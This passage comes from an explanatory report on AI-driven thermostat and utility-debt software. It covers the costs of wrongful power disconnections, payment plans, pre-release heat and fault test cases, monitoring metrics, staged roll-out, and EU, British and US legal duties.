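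Instead of disconnecting a home, a utility can limit its power. EDF, the largest French supplier, limits non-paying homes to about 1 kW, a level designed for French winters. That would run a refrigerator and the 350-watt oxygen concentrator described earlier, but not the couple's air conditioner, which needs 1.4 kW on average to hold 25 °C on a 42 °C day. Their desert home would become dangerously hot.

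### What errors cost

An Australian estimate published at the start of December 2026 can be used to compare the cost of a wrongful disconnection with that of an unpaid debt. The Queenslander's *Cutting power to Aussie households costs $207m per year* (2026) reports on a study by the consultancy Reform Matters for Energy Consumers Australia, a consumer body. The study estimates that electricity disconnections cost the community A$207 million a year, or A$4,900 each, to collect an average debt of A$1,800. Retailers pay about A$300 of the A$4,900. Governments, charities and support services pay about A$2,700, and the household pays about A$1,900 in spoiled food, fees, interest and health costs.

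The table applies these figures to 1,000 overdue accounts, each owing A$1,800. It assumes that:

- 600 households cannot pay and 400 can
- disconnecting a household that can pay recovers the whole debt and costs A$500, including the retailer's A$300
- disconnecting a household that cannot pay recovers nothing and costs A$4,900
- an "80% model" correctly classifies 80% of each group, and the retailer disconnects everyone it classifies as able to pay
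- a payment plan costs the retailer A$100 per account and recovers a fifth of the debt

| Policy | Wrongful disconnections | Debt recovered | Total cost | Net result for the community | Net result for the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect everyone | 600 | A$720,000 | A$3,140,000 | −A$2,420,000 | +A$420,000 |
| 80% model | 120 | A$576,000 | A$748,000 | −A$172,000 | +A$444,000 |
| 95% model | 30 | A$684,000 | A$337,000 | +A$347,000 | +A$561,000 |
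| Payment plan for everyone | 0 | A$360,000 | A$100,000 | +A$260,000 | +A$260,000 |

The retailer has a net gain even when it disconnects everyone, because others pay most of the cost. A model trained on the retailer's own accounts would therefore recommend disconnection in cases where the community loses. Each wrongful disconnection cancels the gain from almost four correct ones, so the community breaks even only if at least 79% of the disconnected households can pay. With the 80% model, 73% of them can.

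These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 400 households could not pay, the 80% model would produce a gain of A$232,000. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of households that cannot pay. The Essential Services Commission reports that 40% of customers disconnected in the Australian state of Victoria in March 2026 had already received help with their bills. Others may have struggled without asking for help.

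The cost estimate is also uncertain. It includes A$88 million in state government assistance, some of which may pay overdue bills and so be a transfer rather than a cost. Excluding all of it reduces the cost of a wrongful disconnection to about A$2,800 and turns the 80% model's loss into a gain of about A$80,000. The payment plan would still do better. However, the table counts recovered debt as a gain for the community, although it only moves money from a household to a company. The table also leaves out deaths. Governments usually value preventing a death at several million dollars, so one death would outweigh every gain in the table.

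### Who pays the unpaid bills

Utilities argue that other customers cover unpaid debt through higher rates. In the Californian case, they said that limiting what they could collect would let arrears grow, which would hurt both the people in debt and everyone else. The commission partly agreed. It noted that many customers who are up to date on their bills also struggle but earn too much to qualify for a discount. It also said that if customers could reconnect any number of times without paying anything, disconnections would serve no purpose.

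American households owed $23–24 billion in unpaid electricity and gas bills in 2025, about 31% more than at the end of 2023, according to E Source's *Arrearages negatively impact utilities and their customers*. Only a small part of this becomes a loss for utilities. E Source puts electric utilities' historical bad-debt ratio at about 0.20% and says many now report two to three times that. If the ratio is a share of revenue and other customers cover all the losses, the couple pay about 27 cents of their $134 July bill for other people's bad debt at the historical ratio, and 54 to 80 cents at the higher ones.

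In Australia, the AER's *Review of payment difficulty protections in the NECF* (2025) cites a 2022 estimate that customer debt costs retailers A$188 million a year, including A$36 million spent on recovering it. That is close to the A$207 million that disconnections cost the community, although the estimates cover different years. The debt remains after disconnection, and a customer who never reconnects stops contributing to the cost of the grid.

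A stronger version of the utilities' argument is that some people pay only because they fear disconnection. The table omits their payments because it covers only accounts already overdue. If the threat disappeared, some people who can afford their bills would probably pay late. This is a reason to let utilities keep disconnecting customers they know can pay, but it does not justify disconnecting people whose ability to pay is unknown.

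Direct evidence on this question is scarce. RMIT University's study of protections in Spain, France and Ireland concluded that countries could phase out disconnections without destabilising their electricity markets. California may provide better data because its utilities must report for three years on how the new heat rule affects arrears.

Utilities also collect money when customers pay late. The Energy Equity Project, which campaigns against disconnections, says Ameren Illinois told financial regulators that late fees and similar charges bring in about $32 million a year. A model whose objective counts these fees as income would be rewarded for letting small debts grow.

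### Using the same prediction to help

A model that predicts missed payments can also identify households that need help, often before they fall behind. The Public Advocates Office, an independent arm of the CPUC, proposed using California's ranking of debts by age to find such households. It argued that an old debt can indicate hardship, so the utilities should offer customers at the top of the ranking longer plans, lower payments or debt relief.

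Errors do much less harm when the model is used only to offer help. Giving the couple a 15% discount they didn't need would cost about $20 a month, while wrongly disconnecting a household costs thousands of dollars and occasionally leads to a death. A model may therefore be accurate enough to decide which households to call even if it is too inaccurate to decide which to disconnect.

In a survey of 40 utilities in late 2025, E Source found that at the median utility 11% of customers were in arrears but only 7% were receiving financial assistance. Software could check which customers in arrears are missing a discount they qualify for and enrol them automatically where the law allows.

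Payment plans can also recover more money than threats of disconnection. Under Massachusetts's arrearage management programme, utilities recover a larger share of what they bill to enrolled customers. The Regulatory Assistance Project reports that at one utility the share rose by roughly 50% after enrolment. Customers who join may be more motivated to pay, so the plan may not explain all of the improvement. The Project argues that if all customers cover unpaid bills, regulators should also count the savings from preventing them.

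Repayment plans fail when the payments are too high. In the Californian proceeding, several parties asked why so many customers default on existing plans. Software that forecasts bills could schedule repayments for the mild months, when households like the couple's have money to spare.

A utility can build this distinction into the objective. The software should minimise the number of homes without power and the growth of debt, with the heat, medical and minimum-debt rules as hard limits. It may automatically start help, such as a discount, a payment plan or a phone call, but it should never start a disconnection. Only a member of staff should make that decision, and only after someone has spoken to the household and has evidence that it can pay. If nobody answers, the next step should be a visit.

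## Testing, monitoring and legal duties

A utility can forbid its software to start a disconnection, and a thermostat maker can write a 26 °C limit into its controller. These rules protect people only if the software follows them in real homes. Companies therefore have to test the whole specification before release, in the situations most likely to make it fail, and keep checking afterwards. Few laws require this yet. As of December 2026, most EU and British rules for such software are drafts or take effect in 2027 or later.

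### Seven cases to run before release

Developers should run each case in the example house and in one that leaks heat twice as fast, then repeat it with a worn air conditioner and a sensor that reads half a degree low. In the cases below, it is 42 °C outside in the afternoon and the residents are over 60.

| Case | What the test does | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Four-day heatwave | Nights stay above 30 °C | Rooms stay within the health limits. If the equipment cannot manage that, the software warns people beforehand and keeps the breach as small as possible |
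| Price spike | Electricity costs $9 per kWh for four hours | No room passes its limit, and the residents see the cost in advance |
| Failing compressor | Cooling power drops from 10 kW to 3 kW at two o'clock | The alarm sounds within 30 minutes, and the home refuses all grid requests |
| Lost internet link | The connection drops just after an event begins | The thermostat restarts the cooling by itself before the limit, and the override still works |
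| Wrong occupancy reading | The sensor reports an empty house while somebody is ill in bed | The limits are the same as in an occupied house |
| Account near its limit | A prepayment meter has $20 left | The residents learn the same day how long the credit will last and where to get help |
| Undeclared oxygen concentrator | An unregistered device draws 350 watts | The software never caps the home's total power or switches off a plug it cannot identify |

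The compressor fault is harder to detect than a total breakdown, which takes the example house past the 28 °C alarm threshold in under an hour and a half. With 3 kW of cooling left, the house warms by only 0.4 °C in the first hour and takes almost seven hours to reach 28 °C. A controller without the half-hour fault check could miss the problem all afternoon.

In the prepayment case, $20 would last the couple about four and a half days if they kept the house at 26 °C and the outdoor temperature averaged 36.2 °C. Letting the house warm to 28 °C would add less than a day, so an early warning helps them far more than a warmer setting.

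Regulators are still working on how to find homes with medical equipment. AEMC's *Improving life support processes* (2026) sets out a new Australian rule on how energy companies register and serve these homes. The software must also pass its tests in unregistered homes, which it can do only if it treats every unknown device as one that must stay on.

If a controller passes 300 varied test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Among 100,000 homes, that would be about 1,000 failures. Engineers should therefore also test the safety layer directly by sending it the worst commands they can think of.

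### What simulators can and cannot show

BOPTEST, an open-source testing framework, simulates several buildings in detail, including houses. A controller under test sends commands, receives simulated measurements and gets scores for energy, cost, emissions and discomfort, so researchers can compare two controllers in the same house and weather. CityLearn simulates a whole neighbourhood, where controllers manage batteries, hot-water tanks and heat pumps in many buildings, so it suits aggregators better.

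Both can show whether a controller cuts cooling when the price rises, or whether it creates a new peak when every home restarts at eight o'clock. However, BOPTEST's standard discomfort score is an average over a building's zones, so a developer has to check each zone's temperature to find a hot bedroom.

Housing in poor condition is much harder to simulate. Models usually assume that equipment works, but a rented house may have a blocked filter, a window that doesn't close and a landlord who ignores calls. Developers can add leaks and faults, but they have to guess how common these are. Thermostat records from low-income homes would give better figures because they show how fast rooms warm when the cooling stops.

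Residents are even harder to simulate. Neither simulator models arrears or a couple who switch everything off after opening a bill, and simulated residents such as those in EnergyBridge reflect what a language model expects people to do. A good simulation result is a reason to begin a small trial, but it is very weak evidence about how frail or indebted people will fare.

### What to measure

Once real homes are using the controller, the company should report at least five results.

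| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Heat exposure | Degree-hours beyond the health limit in the worst-off 5% of homes, and the number of homes above 31 °C | The sensor may be in the coolest room |
| Bill | Average bill compared with similar homes without the controller | Bills also fall when people go without cooling |
| Overrides | Share of events that a resident cancelled | The rate falls if unhappy households leave or cannot work the device |
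| Complaints | Number per 1,000 homes, by subject | People in the most trouble may not complain |
| Disconnections | Homes that lost supply for non-payment or ran out of credit, and for how long | Some homes lose supply several times |

Measuring the software's effect on a household's bill requires a fair comparison. Last year's bill is a poor baseline because the weather and prices change, and a shadow bill compares tariffs but doesn't show how much energy the household would have used without the software. The best method is to choose some homes at random and leave them on an ordinary thermostat schedule with the same health limits and alarms. Households that already go without heating or cooling need particular attention. Ofgem's *Load control consumer protection guidance* (2026) suggests asking customers whether they underheat their homes and whether this will affect their baseline and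 possible savings.

The company should break down each result by income, age and health, using answers that residents give voluntarily. It should report residents who don't answer as a separate group, since they may include those most at risk. It should always present the heat and bill figures together.

### How an average hides harm

Suppose an aggregator controls 1,000 homes, of which 950 are like the example house and 50 leak heat twice as fast. Each has a 10 kW air conditioner and normally stays at 26 °C. During a two-hour event, the old software raises the setting to 27 °C. The new version cools the rooms beforehand and then keeps the air conditioner off for the two hours.

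The new plan works well in the ordinary houses, which are still below 26 °C when the event ends. As calculated earlier, the leaky houses pass 26 °C after 35 minutes, and reach 29.9 °C by the end. With 42 °C outside, their air conditioners then need almost three and a half hours to cool them back to 26 °C.

| Degree-hours above 26 °C per event | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| 950 ordinary homes | 1.9 | 0 |
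| 50 leaky homes | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| Average of all homes | 1.9 | 0.4 |

Average exposure falls by about three-quarters, but exposure in the worst 5% of homes almost quadruples. A company that published only the average, or even the median, would report a success. The temperature-based release described earlier would prevent the harm, but developers who tested only the ordinary house would have no reason to add it.

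Small groups have the opposite problem, because their disconnection rates vary a lot by chance. Suppose that 5% of households with low incomes, an older resident and a serious illness lose their supply each year. Among 40 such households, the company should expect two disconnections a year, but there is a 13% chance of seeing none and a 14% chance of seeing four or more. The rate could therefore go from zero one year to 10% or more the next with no change in the software. Among 4,000 such households, the count would usually fall between about 173 and 227.

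Companies can pool data from several seasons, or combine results with other companies, and publish a range with each figure. Measuring degree-hours also helps, because it produces data from every home, while disconnections are rare. Even with these methods, companies shouldn't wait for statistics after a serious case. If one person with lung disease spends a night at 32 °C because of the software, somebody should investigate that week.

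### Release in stages, with a rule for stopping

A staged roll-out starts with a few hundred homes and expands when the results are good. Most software companies already release this way, but they decide when to expand by counting days or users. A company releasing a heating or cooling controller should expand only after the controller has worked well in difficult weather, because good results in a mild April don't show how it will perform in July. The company might require ten days above 38 °C, with leaky homes in the sample, before it expands. Frail households should usually come last, but they should get early access to features that protect them, such as fault alarms.

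The company should also write down in advance what will stop the release. A reasonable rule would halt it if:

- the software keeps the cooling off in any home above 31 °C
- it interrupts a medical device
- exposure in the worst-off 5% of homes is more than a fifth higher than in the comparison group for a week

The thresholds are judgements, but choosing them early makes a bad result harder to explain away. Stopping the AI should return every home to a plain thermostat that follows the resident's setting, and engineers need to rehearse this switch too.

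Residents need a record they can read without help. For the couple, one entry might be: "Tuesday 16:05. Cooling paused for the grid. Room 23.0 °C. Restarts at 25.5 °C or at 18:00." The device should keep the detailed record in the home, and the residents should decide who sees it.

Households also need a person to call who can reverse a decision the same day. If a household disputes a debt, its supply should stay on until that person has answered. Ofgem expects companies to be easy to contact, to act quickly on mistakes, and to keep watching for customers who become vulnerable after joining. Companies must do this without collecting diagnoses, and the short question asked when consent is renewed each year would identify many of these customers.

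Most air conditioners outlast the software support for the thermostats that control them. When Google stopped supporting its oldest Nest thermostats in October 2025, owners could no longer control them by phone but could still turn the dial. Households should expect to keep at least this manual control. A company's final update should switch off grid events and price optimisation, leave the health limits and local alarms running, and tell residents that nobody is monitoring the home any longer. In case the company goes bankrupt before sending this update, the thermostat should make the same changes by itself after losing contact with the service for a set time.

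From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected devices to fix security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. It will not require them to keep a thermostat's remote service running.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or heating, but the category is narrow and may not cover a controller that helps balance the grid. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that the system must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and that a government must have officially designated the organisation using it as critical.

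The category is about protecting the network, whereas an aggregator that warms 10,000 bedrooms endangers the people in them. The European Commission excludes software that forecasts demand to optimise the grid. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances, even though it accepts that errors in them could affect the electricity supply. Home thermostats are therefore outside the category, and so are most aggregators. Software that sheds load automatically to prevent a blackout comes closer to qualifying if a designated network company runs it.

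A thermostat could still be high-risk as part of a regulated product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a thermostat that learns routines to improve comfort and save energy is a safety component if its failure could endanger health, but not if failure would cause only discomfort or higher bills. The Commission adds that this depends on foreseeable use, particularly by children and vulnerable people. For the couple in the desert house, a failed thermostat would endanger their health.

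However, the product must also need an outside safety assessment or an equivalent check, and most thermostats probably don't. Many of them fall under the EU's radio equipment law, which lets manufacturers assess electrical and health safety themselves. It sets stricter conditions for some other aspects of radio equipment, so the result is not certain. Makers also have an incentive to leave out health limits and heat alarms. Advertising these features gives a thermostat a safety function, while a maker that omits them can describe its product as a comfort device.

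Debt software is more likely to count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes, and the Act's preamble gives access to electricity as one reason for including it. A model that scores customers by how likely they are to pay comes close to that description, particularly if the score affects who loses supply.

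None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), moved the start date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products follow on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). McCann FitzGerald says listed systems in use before the December 2027 date stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. A private utility that installs a debt model before then could therefore keep it for years without meeting the new duties.

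### Britain's load control licence

Britain plans to license the companies that control household equipment for the grid. Under DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), updated with the government's decision in August 2026, applications open in March 2027 and companies will need a licence from March 2028, subject to Parliament. Ofgem's decision, published the same day, puts the start of enforcement at the end of 2027.

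The licence covers electric car chargers, home batteries and electric heating, including heat pumps and hot-water tanks, but not air conditioners. DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026) also proposes to exempt companies that control appliances only to benefit the consumer, and not to provide services to network operators or electricity traders. A company that controls a thermostat only to cut the household's bill would then need no licence, although its software could leave the rooms just as cold as an aggregator's would.

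For the companies it does cover, Ofgem's guidance addresses several problems like the couple's. Companies must get explicit permission and, before sign-up, take reasonable steps to flag risks and check that the service suits the customer, especially when it controls heating. Ofgem suggests asking whether the customer has medical needs and whether they could afford a higher heating bill. It also warns that people may sit in the cold to earn savings. In its example, a small flat that spends £50 a month on electric heating saves £1 to £3.

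However, the guidance sets no minimum temperature and says only that companies "should" offer an override. It is advisory, and only the licence is enforceable. Ofgem's separate 2025 guidance on the ethical use of AI in energy also sets out good practice without creating new legal duties.

Ofgem's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026) describes how it will check compliance. Companies will report complaints every quarter, publish a complaints report every year and join the Energy Ombudsman scheme, which settles disputes. They will also report yearly on matters such as how they identify vulnerable customers. For the first year or two Ofgem intends mainly to support companies, though it can act sooner on serious harm.

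Complaints are a poor way to find people who do not notice the cold or blame themselves for it, so Ofgem should also ask for indoor temperatures. If Ofgem does not decide on a licence application within nine months, the company receives its licence automatically. This protects firms from delays, but it could let one start without a completed check.

### State rules in the United States

American protections come mainly from state utility commissions, and most regulate programmes or disconnections rather than the software behind them. Texas requires that load-reduction programmes not harm registered critical-care customers, and California stops disconnections when dangerous heat is forecast. Such rules apply whether staff or software made the decision, so a utility cannot excuse a wrongful disconnection by blaming its model.

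Commissions regulate utilities and, in some states, electricity retailers and aggregators, but a thermostat bought in a shop is usually outside their authority. When the thermostat's maker joins a utility's programme, the commission can set conditions for that programme. It could require the local health limit, the comparison group and the stopping rule before it lets the utility recover the costs from customers.

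### Who answers for harm

Suppose the couple's rooms reach 30 °C during an event. The aggregator sent the request, the thermostat failed to restart the cooling, and the utility had not passed on a medical registration. Each company can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without another company's mistake.

Britain's licence distinguishes between the company that creates or changes the control signal and the one that has the contract with the household. A firm that does both needs one licence covering both activities. The consumer protection conditions bind the firm with the contract, so the household knows which firm to complain to. But a thermostat maker that does neither has no duties under the licence. Ofgem also plans to excuse licensed electricity suppliers from some conditions where their existing licence protects customers.

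A revised EU product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. If several companies are liable for the same injury, each can be required to pay full compensation, so an injured resident would not have to work out each firm's share first. The directive does not cover high bills or discomfort.

Contracts can settle much of this before anything goes wrong:

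| Company | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Thermostat maker | Enforcing the temperature limit, the override and the fault alarm, even without the internet |
| Aggregator | Valid consent, safe requests, correct payment and the choice of homes |
| Utility | The tariff, the medical register, debt decisions and disconnection |

The household should not have to work out which firm is responsible for its problem. One company, named on the thermostat, should take the complaint, fix the problem and pay any compensation, then recover the money from whichever firm was at fault. In a grid programme this should be the aggregator, because it profits from the event and chooses its partners. All three firms need to keep time-stamped records of the commands they send and receive, or nobody will be able to find out later why the cooling stayed off.
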